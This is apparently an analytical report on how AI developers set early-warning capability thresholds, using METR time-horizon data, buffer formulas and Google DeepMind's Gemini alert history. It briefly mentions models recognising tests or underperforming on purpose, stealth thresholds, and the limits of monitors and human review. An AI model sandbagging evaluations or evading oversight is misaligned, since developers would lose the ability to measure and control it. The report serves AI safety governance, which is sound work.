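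With so few long tasks, a handful of results can change a measured horizon substantially. *How to game the METR plot* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks of one to two hours, but that METR put its horizon at 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours. Results on a small share of tasks can also raise a horizon. When METR (2026) left out the 15% of its tasks that are public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from RE-Bench, which Google DeepMind also uses for its alert threshold.

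Google DeepMind also put 95% intervals on Gemini 3 Pro's RE-Bench scores by resampling 24 attempts at each task. These intervals account for random variation between attempts but not for the choice of the five tasks. Their upper ends are also likely to be too low, because the score on most tasks is the best of 16 attempts, and no resample can contain a better attempt than the best of the original 24. If a model makes a breakthrough in 2% of attempts, there is a 62% chance that none of the 24 includes one, and the interval then leaves out the effect of breakthroughs. A fresh set of 16 attempts would include one 28% of the time.

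### The buffer for random error

Errors in time horizons are roughly multiplicative, so it is easiest to measure the buffer on a logarithmic scale, in doublings. Let σ be the standard error of a measurement, also in doublings. The early-warning level must then satisfy

log₂(critical threshold) − log₂(early-warning level) ≥ z·σ

where z depends on how often the developer is willing to miss a model that has reached the threshold. The test misses such a model only if its score falls below the true value by more than the buffer. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this happens 2.5% of the time when z is 1.96, 1% of the time when z is 2.33, and 0.1% of the time when z is 3.09.

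Suppose a developer sets the critical threshold at a 16-hour horizon, and its test has a 95% interval that spans a factor of two either way. One doubling then equals 1.96σ, so σ is about 0.51 doublings. Accepting a 2.5% chance of a miss requires a buffer of one doubling, which puts the early-warning level at 8 hours. A 1% chance requires about 1.2 doublings and a level of 7 hours. A 0.1% chance requires about 1.6 doublings and a level of 5.4 hours, so the buffer grows by little more than half a doubling when misses become 25 times rarer.

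The buffer also produces early alarms. With the warning level at 8 hours, a model whose true horizon is 8 hours sets off the alarm half the time, even though the threshold is 16 hours.

The rule becomes impractical when a test is nearly saturated. If the measurement is as uncertain as METR's was for Opus 4.6, the same 16-hour threshold needs a warning level of about 2.9 hours. GPT-5, which METR first measured in August 2025, already exceeds that level. The developer would need harder tasks before it could set a useful warning level.

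METR gives every model largely the same tasks, so if those tasks happen to understate one model's abilities, they will probably understate the next model's too. Testing successive models therefore does not provide independent chances to catch a mistake, and if one model crosses an early-warning level undetected, the next may as well. The shared error does make comparisons between models somewhat more precise than their separate confidence intervals suggest.

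Doubling a task's length also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A buffer of three doublings in the lower range would have given little protection. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of task length, so the rule is more trustworthy for current models, at least up to the length of the longest tasks analysed.

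### When testers underestimate a model

The elicitation gap is the difference between what testers get out of a model and what a more determined or better-equipped user could get. Part of it comes from the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. METR compared two scaffolds when it changed its testing software. On the same tasks, o3 and GPT-4o both scored significantly better with the old scaffold. The horizon was 94 minutes rather than 78 for o3, a factor of 1.2, and 9.2 minutes rather than 6.0 for GPT-4o, a factor of 1.5. On the enlarged set of tasks, the two scaffolds gave nearly the same horizons.

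That comparison probably underestimates the gap, because both set-ups were general-purpose and neither was an all-out attempt to raise scores. Google DeepMind likewise tested Gemini 3 Pro on RE-Bench with a barely changed scaffold from the original 2024 study. Its researchers may well have had better tools for their own work by then.

A modest gain in success rate can mean a large gain in time horizon. In METR's model, the odds of success fall as tasks get longer, at a rate set by a slope, β. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success but only about 70 minutes at 80%, which gives a β of roughly 0.6. If a better scaffold raised the model's success rate on 12-hour tasks from 50% to 60%, the odds would rise from 1 to 1.5, and the horizon would grow by a factor of 1.5^(1/0.6), or about 2. A gain of ten percentage points from a better scaffold would therefore use up a buffer of one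 doubling.

Extra attempts can easily provide that much. GPT-5 succeeded at least once on about two thirds of the tasks near its horizon, so a user who could recognise a correct answer and kept trying until one appeared would succeed on about two thirds of them instead of half. The effect is larger when successes are rare. Google DeepMind makes between 10 and 200 attempts at each cybersecurity challenge, depending on the model and the difficulty, and counts the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds. A model that succeeds in 2% of attempts has an 18% chance of solving a challenge in 10 attempts and a 98% chance in 200.

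Models may also recognise that they are being tested, or underperform deliberately, which would widen the gap further.

The z·σ rule does not account for any of this. In the earlier example, suppose weak elicitation halves every measured horizon. A model at the 16-hour threshold would then score 8 hours on average, which is the early-warning level, so the test would miss it half the time instead of 2.5% of the time.

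More testing can make this worse. Suppose the developer uses four times as many tasks, which halves σ, and follows the rule by shrinking the buffer to half a doubling. The early-warning level rises to 11.3 hours, but the model still scores about 8, now with less variation, so the test misses the model 97.5% of the time. The developer is measuring the wrong quantity more precisely, and the smaller buffer makes up for less of the resulting error.

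The developer therefore needs a separate allowance, *b*, for the elicitation gap, which makes the buffer *b* + z·σ. In the example, *b* is one doubling, so the early-warning level should be 4 hours with the original test or about 5.7 hours with the more precise one. Adding tasks and attempts reduces only z·σ. To reduce *b*, testers have to improve the tools or prompts, or increase the computing budget.

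A developer can estimate *b* by giving a second team more time and money to raise the score. The improvement is a lower bound on *b*, because a third team might raise the score further.

### When tests flatter a model

Other biases make models look more capable than they are. METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, and METR found that models perform substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. METR also probably overestimates how long its tasks take humans, because the people it timed knew less about each task than someone who does similar work every day.

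AI horizons may be much longer in tests than in real research. METR measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that on OpenAI's research work, agents completed without help only 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours. The models differ, but the 50% horizon on that work must be somewhere near two to four hours, several times shorter than METR's result.

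In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds a wider gap at 80% success. Using OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and similar data from Google, Naam calculated that benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as horizons on real work at OpenAI, and 41 times as long at Google. Both ratios exceed five doublings. The ratios are rough, since Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from an index of general ability, and some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But even a much smaller gap would exceed the random error in METR's measurements.

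Statistical choices add smaller biases. In March, METR found that reasonable alternatives to its fitted curve lowered recent horizons by up to 35%. Errors in the estimated lengths of the longest tasks probably also inflated the leading models' horizons, by perhaps 30%, though METR could not rule out any value from zero to 60%. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that counting people's failed attempts would instead raise horizons by 28% to 47%. If human times were systematically wrong by as much as two people's times usually differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3.

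Biases of this kind hardly affect the trend. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change the growth rate. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* likewise argues that ignoring differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length shifts the level of the horizons but barely affects forecasts. These biases do matter for a warning level, because the developer defines its critical threshold by real work, such as replacing a research team, and must then decide which test score corresponds to it. If the scores are off by a factor of two and the developer doesn't know it, the warning will come one doubling time too early or too late.

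Tests that overstate models' abilities cause early alarms. Relying on this bias to cancel the elicitation gap and leaving out *b* would be unsafe, because the size of the bias varies with the type of work. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. Training models on messier work could also quickly close the gap between test scores and performance on real work. Test scores might hardly change, but the developer would lose the margin it was counting on.

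### Google DeepMind's "cannot rule out" verdict

Google DeepMind allows for measurement error without using a formula. When it decides whether a model may have reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL), it adds a safety margin for uncertainty, including the limits of its tests and its analysis of possible threats. If the evidence does not exclude the CCL, it classifies the model as "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies safeguards accordingly.

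The alert threshold allows for progress before the next assessment, whereas the safety margin allows for mistakes in assessing the model the company has just tested. A model could receive the verdict because the evidence is poor, even if the experts' best estimate puts it well short of a CCL.

A developer could apply the same principle numerically by treating a model as having reached a threshold whenever the upper end of the model's interval does. Under that rule, Opus 4.6 would have counted as reaching any threshold up to 66 hours. A developer with an imprecise test would have to apply safeguards sooner, which would give it a good reason to improve the test.

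Google DeepMind's version also covers doubts that σ leaves out, such as whether the company has thought of the right route to harm. But the company doesn't specify how large the margin is or how confident it must be to rule something out. One expert might accept a 10% chance that the model is at the CCL and another at most 1%, and both could say they had followed the policy. The company can also withdraw the verdict after further analysis of the same model, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in the domain that covers biological and chemical weapons. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its current framework that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

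### A fixed margin or expert judgement

A developer can set a fixed margin before seeing a new model's score, and outsiders can check whether the developer kept to it. The margin can also cover ordinary mistakes. In March, METR corrected a calculation error, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. A one-doubling buffer would have covered an error of that size in either direction.

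A buffer of fixed size soon becomes outdated. In the table above, the distance from estimate to upper limit grows from 0.7 doublings for o3 to 2.5 for Opus 4.6, so a margin based on o3 would have been far too small for Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave up its fixed buffer partly because it doubted that anyone could predict the right size. A developer can partly avoid this problem by fixing z and recalculating σ for each test.

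Experts can notice things that a score doesn't show. In two of the 11 hard cybersecurity challenges that Gemini 3 Pro solved, it had found an unintended shortcut. Google DeepMind's specialists read the transcripts, concluded that the model could probably have solved both as intended, and kept them in the total, which would have been 9 under strict scoring. Some biases can be estimated only through this kind of judgement, because resampling cannot show what a better scaffold would have achieved.

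Expert judgement has wide error bars too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to the company, but much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central estimate as about twice the earlier rate of progress, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

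If that is a 95% interval, it spans a factor of about 1.5 either way. With the critical threshold set at a doubling of the rate of progress, the z·σ rule would put the early-warning level at about 1.3 times the earlier rate. A measurement of 1.3 would have an interval from about 0.9 to 2, so the company could not tell whether progress had doubled or had not sped up at all.

The best approach is probably to use the formula for random error and expert judgment for bias, with the formula setting the minimum buffer. A developer would publish σ, z and the resulting early-warning level before testing a model. Experts could then lower the level if they thought the elicitation gap was large. To raise it, and so shrink the buffer, they would need new measurements, such as a second team's failure to improve the score, and not just confidence that the model was still far from dangerous.

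## How much buffer fast progress and slow preparation require

The buffer has to allow for measurement error, because a model's true ability may exceed its score on the day of the test. It also has to cover how much models improve while the developer waits for the next assessment and then builds safeguards.

### The combined rule

Let *I* be the assessment interval, *P* the preparation time, and *T* the time in which the time horizon of the developer's best model doubles, all in months. Let *e* = *b* + z·σ be the allowance for error, in doublings.

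Suppose a model scores just below the early-warning level, so no alarm goes off. Its true ability may already be *e* doublings above that level. The next assessment comes *I* months later and sets off the alarm, and the safeguards are ready *P* months after that. In the meantime, the developer's best model has gained (*I* + *P*) ÷ *T* doublings. For the safeguards to be ready before any model reaches the critical threshold, the developer needs

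buffer ≥ (*I* + *P*) ÷ *T* + *e*

The interval *I* has to run from one assessment result to the next. If an assessment starts on time but takes six weeks longer than the last one, *I* grows by six weeks.

The inputs in the examples below are illustrative unless a source is named. METR (2026) gives a doubling time of about 7 months for its original data, from 2019 to 2025. With that doubling time, an interval of 4 months, a preparation time of 8 months and one doubling for error, the buffer is 12 ÷ 7 + 1, or about 2.7 doublings, a factor of about 6.6. If the critical threshold were a time horizon of 160 hours, roughly a working month, the early-warning level would have to be about 24 hours.

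Progress is now faster. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. With the other inputs unchanged, the buffer is 12 ÷ 3.6 + 1, or 4.3 doublings, a factor of about 20. This puts the early-warning level at 8 hours.

A developer that kept the smaller buffer would have its safeguards ready almost six months late. After setting aside one doubling for error, it would have 1.7 doublings left for growth. At the new pace, those would last about six months, and the developer needs twelve months to prepare.

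### When each doubling is shorter than the last

The rule treats the doubling time as constant. If AI systems speed up AI research, each doubling may take less time than the one before. Suppose the first takes *T* months and each later one takes *r* times as long as its predecessor. Then *n* doublings take

*T* × (1 − *r*ⁿ) ÷ (1 − *r*)

months. To find the buffer, the developer sets this equal to *I* + *P*, solves for *n*, and adds *e*.

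If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, twelve months contain 3.8 doublings, compared with 3.3 at a constant pace. Adding one doubling for error makes the buffer 4.8 doublings, or a factor of about 29. If each doubling takes 20% less time, the buffer is 5.9 doublings, or a factor of about 61.

If each doubling takes 20% less time than the last, the doubling times add up to a finite total of 3.6 ÷ 0.2, or 18 months. Every future doubling fits into that period, so no buffer can cover a wait of 18 months or longer, no matter how far a developer lowers its early-warning level. Real progress would reach some limit first, so this is not a forecast of infinite ability. The required buffer becomes impractical well before 18 months, since a wait of 16 months requires a factor of about 1,800.

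The table gives the required factor for three preparation times, always with a 4-month interval and one doubling for error.

| Preparation time | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | 3.6 months, then 10% less each time | 3.6 months, then 20% less each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 3.6 | 6.3 | 6.6 | 7.0 |
| 8 months | 6.6 | 20 | 29 | 61 |
| 20 months | 22 | 203 | about 2,800 | no buffer is enough |

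Accelerating progress hardly changes the buffer a developer needs if preparing safeguards takes two months, but greatly increases it if preparation takes twenty. A developer that doesn't know whether progress will accelerate can therefore make the buffer it needs depend much less on acceleration by preparing faster.

### Why the sixfold rule left so little time

Anthropic's first policy set a sixfold buffer in effective compute and required a test after every fourfold increase. At the 35-fold yearly growth that Anthropic later estimated for 2018 to 2024, effective compute grows sixfold in about six months (ln 6 ÷ ln 35 of a year) and fourfold in 4.7 months. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the warning level and Anthropic tests again 4.7 months later, with about six weeks left to prepare.

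The policy also called for tests every three months. If staff ran the full set of tests on their newest model each time, the worst case would improve to about three months of preparation. Neither figure allows for error in the tests. If the tests could be wrong by one doubling of effective compute, the sixfold buffer shrinks to threefold, which lasts 3.7 months. Tests run at every fourfold increase are 4.7 months apart, so a model could reach the dangerous level before the next test.

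The 35-fold estimate is uncertain because it includes an informally guessed factor of three for improvements after training. Without that factor, growth is about 12-fold a year, and the sixfold buffer lasts nearly nine months, leaving about two months for preparation after a fourfold interval. If progress were instead twice as fast as the estimate, with 35-fold growth every six months, the buffer would last three months and leave three weeks for preparation.

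A factor of six in effective compute is also a much smaller buffer than a factor of six in time horizon. Effective compute grew sixfold in six months, while a horizon that doubles every seven months would grow only about 1.8 times in that period. A buffer that covered a year of waiting plus one doubling for error would have needed a factor of 70 in effective compute, more than ten times what Anthropic chose.

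### How fast the doublings are coming

Estimates of the doubling time have fallen recently. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put it at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to August. METR's newer figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days. If the 185-day figure applies to mid-2024 and the 110-day figure to mid-2026, there were about five doublings between those dates, each taking roughly 10% less time than the last. The third column of figures in the table is therefore plausible.

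The evidence that doubling times are steadily shortening is still thin. METR enlarged its task collection in January 2026 and cautioned that it could not directly compare growth rates on the old and new collections over the whole period. It also found the trend somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. An online commentary on that update, *METR Time Horizons*, put growth at about ten times a year, which is also a doubling every 3.6 months. If each doubling since then had taken 10% less time, the figure would have reached about 2.6 months by November. But a trend fitted over a year or more reacts slowly, so the unchanged figure doesn't settle whether doubling times are shortening.

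The older data also favours steady growth. In March 2025, METR compared several curves and found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, on which all future doublings would happen within a finite time. But its data ended that month, before AI systems did much of the work at AI companies.

If the doubling time were off by 10%, about the most that ErnestScribbler's reanalysis allowed for, the factor of 20 would become between 16 and 26. ErnestScribbler could not test whether the people METR timed on hard tasks were more skilled than those it timed on easy ones. If they were, METR's listed times for the hard tasks would be too short for a typical expert, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows.

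Most of these measurements come from tasks that a computer can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes METR's attempt to test models on other kinds of tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But two verbal grades are not enough to calculate a doubling time, and one of the report's contributors expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

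This matters for the choice of *T*, because replacing a research team takes judgement as well as coding. If judgement improves more slowly, using a doubling time from coding tasks would make the buffer too large. Real work provides some support for this, as Naam found that between June and October, the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. But judgement could also improve abruptly, and a developer without a trend for it would have no basis for any number.

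METR warns in the full title of its November report that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. That difficulty increases *e*. It also makes *T* less certain, because a trend depends heavily on its most recent points.

METR's trend also covers public models, whereas a developer has to base its buffer on the best model it has, released or not. Mowshowitz reports that in METR's study of Anthropic, adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up in AI progress from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. He also notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Developers who rely on expert forecasts of AI progress should leave room for misses of that size.

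### From under 1% to 26% in six months

AI's growing role in AI research is another sign of the pace. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies report how much of their AI research AI performs. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in February 2026 and about 26% in August, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. On the scale, which Anthropic borrowed from the research group Epoch AI, a model leads a task when it does most of the work from high-level instructions and people only supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the measured work but did none of it with full autonomy.

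Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude models investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how automated it was. The result therefore depends on Claude's judgement of its own role. Anthropic has not had outsiders check it, though it plans to have independent evaluators monitor such figures.

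The exact share may be off, but the increase is too large to come from ordinary grading errors if Anthropic graded both months the same way. It is also far larger than the growth in time horizon, which roughly triples in six months at 3.6 months per doubling. A modest gain in ability can raise the share sharply when many similar tasks stop needing a person to lead them.

This makes the share a poor early-warning level by itself. If it followed an S-shaped curve from 1% in February to 26% in August, it would have passed 5% in early May, only about three months before it reached 26%, and would pass 50% in October. Two points cannot support a real forecast, and Mowshowitz quotes a slower extrapolation in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027. Still, a developer that waited until AI had taken over a visible share of its research would probably have only months to prepare. The illustrative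 case calls for eight months, and a company's record may suggest more.

### Whether computing power will slow the acceleration

AI systems can write code and propose experiments, but running those experiments takes chips, and more AI researchers would not quickly produce more of them. If computation keeps growing 4.2-fold a year, the rate used in Anthropic's 35-fold estimate, algorithms and post-training methods would have to improve 2.7 times as fast to double the overall pace of progress.

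*METR Time Horizons* gives another reason to expect a slowdown. It argues that growth will fall back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of computing spending. A company can increase a small budget tenfold by moving money from elsewhere, but a large budget can grow only about as fast as total spending. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates three points at which the feedback could weaken. More capable models must supply more useful research labour, that labour must produce more research even when computing power is fixed, and the research must produce better models. Davidson thinks METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed rules out the strongest claims that limited computing power would prevent such a speed-up. But a shortage of computing power may still limit progress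 later. The benefits of some algorithms may also be visible only in very large training runs, so researchers could not find them by running many small experiments.

Mowshowitz reports that METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. Outsiders cannot properly weigh this finding because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

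People can also limit how fast AI research moves. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human code review as the new constraint inside Anthropic, now that Claude writes so much code. This limit is weaker than a shortage of chips, because a company can remove it by having models do more of the review. The company would then lose a safeguard just as it sped up, which is a reason not to count slow review as part of the buffer.

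The calculation becomes manageable again if there is a limit to how short the doubling time can get. Suppose each doubling takes 20% less time than the last until the doubling time reaches 2.4 months, when a shortage of computing power stops it from falling further. The 12-month wait then needs a buffer of a factor of about 39 instead of 61, and any longer wait also needs only a finite buffer. If a developer were confident only that the doubling time could not fall below 1.8 months, half its present value, it could use that figure throughout. The buffer for a 12-month wait would then be 7.7 doublings, a factor of about 200, which is safe but too large for most purposes.

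A developer that wrongly assumes progress won't accelerate is less badly off than one that relies on an outdated trend. If it sets the buffer at a factor of 20 and each doubling then takes 20% less time, it has a little over nine months instead of twelve, so the safeguards are nearly three months late. If each doubling takes 10% less time, they are just over a month late. Uncertainty about acceleration therefore doesn't justify leaving out the part of the buffer that even steady progress requires.

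### How long safeguards take

Preparation time is the least certain input. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections came twenty months after it first described them, and six months were not enough for OpenAI in cybersecurity. When Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024, it expected to have it in operation by early 2025, roughly eight months later, but that work involved testing and procedures more than any particular security upgrade. These periods give a sense of scale, but none shows how long a company needs if it starts when a model reaches an early-warning level and works without interruption.

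Preparation time also depends on which safeguards the threshold requires. At the lower end, Google DeepMind's 2024 framework listed measures such as restricting who can reach the most valuable models and separating development systems from production. A company can do much of this by changing software and permissions. At the highest security level, people would generally have no access to model weights, even if several acted together. That required chips that keep data encrypted during use and dedicated hardware for training and running valuable models. A company that must replace hardware cannot shorten the work just by assigning more engineers to it.

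Nobody can give a schedule for developing some safeguards. The 2024 framework described its strictest deployment level as an open research problem. At that level, the developer is highly confident that no one can reach the dangerous capability. Anthropic's July 2026 policy recommends that the industry have security of about RAND's level 4 once AI research is automated. Anthropic itself promises to complete "moonshot" research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers. These projects may produce the protection or show that an approach fails, and a company cannot know which in advance.

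When the preparation time is uncertain, using the average in the rule can make the buffer too small. Suppose safeguards are equally likely to take 4 months or 12. The average is 8, which gives the factor of 20, but half the time the safeguards will be four months late. To be ready in both cases, the developer must plan for 12 months, which raises the factor to about 44.

### Lower levels, more frequent tests or earlier safeguards

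A developer can satisfy the rule by lowering its early-warning level, testing more often or doing some of the preparation in advance. The table compares more frequent testing and advance preparation with the original example, keeping one doubling as a margin for error.

| Arrangement | Required factor, doubling every 3.6 months | Required factor, each doubling 20% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Assess every 4 months, prepare for 8 | 20 | 61 |
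| Assess every month, prepare for 8 | 11 | 17 |
| Assess every 4 months, prepare for 2 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Assess every month, prepare for 2 | 3.6 | 3.5 |

Lowering the warning level has no immediate drawback, but it later leads to early alarms and weaker evidence. The calculation also stops being meaningful if the level is too low. With a critical threshold at 160 hours, the factor of 2,800 from the earlier table puts the warning level at about three and a half minutes. Given Fithian's finding about tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, the first few doublings of that buffer would provide hardly any delay.

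Testing more often only partly reduces the buffer needed, because it does not shorten preparation. Even with continuous testing, eight months of preparation and one doubling for error would require a buffer of about a factor of 9. Each METR measurement takes one to two weeks or more, so monthly tests would keep testers busy for much of the year, and if they rushed, they might draw out less of each model's ability. Testing every 2 months instead of every 4 reduces the buffer by 0.56 doublings, but underestimating ability by a further factor of 1.5, the difference between METR's two scaffolds for GPT-4o, would cancel that reduction.

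Capability can also jump from one model to the next. METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months apart, differ by about 1.2 doublings, whereas steady growth at the current pace would have produced 0.7. The estimates are too uncertain to show that the increase exceeded the trend, but a developer that tests only finished models could fail to detect any of such an increase until training is over. Testing during training, as Anthropic's first policy required, would detect part of it earlier.

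Building safeguards in advance reduces the required buffer most in these examples, because preparation is the longest part of the wait. However, it costs money, and the developer may build the wrong safeguards. That risk is smaller for safeguards that are useful against many dangers. Anthropic already runs some of the monitoring that automated research would require. IT之家 reports that in August, one of Anthropic's systems checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents before they took effect and blocked about 0.002% of them. Another reviews completed work, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week and sends the roughly 50 most serious to people. After a warning, a company with such systems would still have to extend and strengthen them, but that should be faster than starting from nothing.

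Developers should start with the work whose length is hardest to predict. This includes research into security against state attackers and any measure that needs new hardware. They can leave routine work, such as changing permissions, until a model reaches the early-warning level, because they know roughly how long it will take.

A developer that has waited can no longer lower its early-warning level. According to Kinniment and colleagues, public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the critical threshold were 160 hours on such tasks, models would reach it after 2.6 more doublings, or in about nine months at the present pace. Setting aside one doubling as a margin for error leaves fewer than six months. A developer that needed eight months to prepare and started at once would still finish more than two months late, unless it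 stopped improving its models for that long.

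## What happened when Gemini models reached alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's safety reports show that Gemini models reached alert thresholds in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons between March 2025 and February 2026, but not in AI research. In October 2026, Google could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had reached the cyber CCL or the TCL for stealth and situational awareness.

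| Model and date of report | Cybersecurity | CBRN weapons | AI research | Stealth and situational awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, May 2025 | Alert; CCL not reached | No alert | No alert | No alert |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Alert; CCL not reached | Alert; CCL not ruled out at release | No alert | CCL not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Alert; CCL not reached | No alert | No alert | CCL not reached |
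| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Alert; CCL not reached | No alert | No alert | No alert |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | CCL not ruled out | Assessed against a CCL and a TCL | No significant end-to-end acceleration | TCL not ruled out |

Google also tests whether models can manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour. Neither Gemini 3 Pro nor Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that alert threshold.

### Seventeen months' notice in cybersecurity

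Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report. In April, Fortune (2025) reported that critics believed this broke commitments Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. The results appear in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May. The public therefore learned of the first alert at least two weeks, and possibly six, after the model's release.

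The model had solved four of the 12 hardest challenges in a new set based on real attacks. Google concluded that it was below both cyber CCLs then in force, one for automating attacks and one for helping human attackers. But it had reached the alert threshold for the second CCL, which a model would meet if it cut the cost of high-impact attacks at least tenfold. Google thought a new version might reach that CCL "in the next few months".

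Google published its safety findings on Argon on 13 October 2026, about 17 months after the May card and 18 and a half months after the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. That gave Google much more notice than OpenAI, which had only about six months between its first High rating in cybersecurity and the first sign of Critical capability. Google's notice was also more than twice the eight months of preparation assumed in the earlier examples.

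The 17-month figure is uncertain, partly because Google rewrote the CCL in September 2025. The new version drops the tenfold cost reduction and requires that a model give enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". If the new level is higher, the change in definition accounts for part of the 17 months. Argon may also still be below the CCL, since Google found only that it could not rule out that the model had reached it.

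### What the cyber alert changed

The cyber alert affected later testing. When Google updated Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025, it repeated some of the cyber tests but not the tests for weapons, AI research or deception, because the March version had reached no alert threshold in those domains. In February 2026 it again did extra cyber testing, this time on Gemini 3.1 Pro, because earlier models had reached the cyber alert threshold. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the Deep Think mode did not make the model more capable in this domain, and made it considerably worse once the company counted the cost of running it.

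The alert's effect on safeguards is harder to determine. In May 2025, Google planned to respond by testing more often and accelerating its mitigations, so some mitigation work must already have been under way. By 1 August it had deployed mitigations for cyber misuse. It did not describe them or say when it had originally planned to deploy them, so outsiders cannot tell how much time the alert saved.

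Google did more before it released Argon widely. Google DeepMind announced the model on 30 September as "rolling out soon" and released it generally about two weeks later. It describes its safety work on the model as "strengthening frontier safeguards before broad availability", and it set up a programme called Fairwind through which cyber defenders can apply for access. The October report has sections on how well the safeguards cover cyber misuse and how well they resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). Google may have delayed general release to wait for these safeguards, but companies also stage releases for commercial reasons.

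The long notice left time for this work, and Google had some protections in place more than a year before it needed them. This is the best evidence in Google's record that an early-warning level can be useful, even when the warning comes too early. The forecast of "the next few months" was wrong, but a developer that prepared on that schedule would have been ready.

### Eleven of 12, then none of 13

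In May and August 2025, Google argued that its models were below the cyber CCL because they still struggled with the 12 hard challenges, which it considered representative of real-world scenarios. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 in November, so Google could no longer make that argument. It then relied on the model's failure to complete any of 13 harder challenges.

Google had commissioned the harder challenges in anticipation of a model passing the old ones, and an alert is supposed to lead to closer testing, so replacing the test was reasonable even if it can look like changing the standard after a model has met it. Most of the old challenges test a single difficult step, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw, while the new ones require a whole attack.

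However, a model that cannot complete attacks on its own may still give human attackers substantial help. Google had written in May that its older autonomous tests could not rule out the CCL for helping attackers, because a model might speed people up in phases the tests did not cover. For example, a model that solves 11 of 12 difficult single steps could be very useful to someone who can do four stages of an attack and needs help only with the fifth. Google DeepMind had used those single steps to measure this help, reasoning that automating even part of the work reduces the resources an attacker needs.

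The score of zero was therefore stronger evidence against full automation than against the CCL it helped to rule out. Google's specialists also reviewed the results, and outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro was faster than people at some well-defined tasks but still had trouble with hard ones. Google may well have been right that the model had not reached the CCL, but the published numbers alone are not enough to establish this.

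It is also unclear what score a model needed to reach the alert threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached it by solving four hard challenges, and Deep Think was still above it with four. In November, Google gave the Gemini 2.5 models a score of six and wrote that Gemini 3 Pro's jump to 11 took it "above the alert threshold". That wording suggests that six was no longer enough, which would mean Google had raised the threshold. But Google also wrote in the same report that the threshold "continues to be met", which suggests that nothing had changed. Scores from different reports are also not strictly comparable, because Google made a few challenges more realistic during 2025 and varied the number of attempts.

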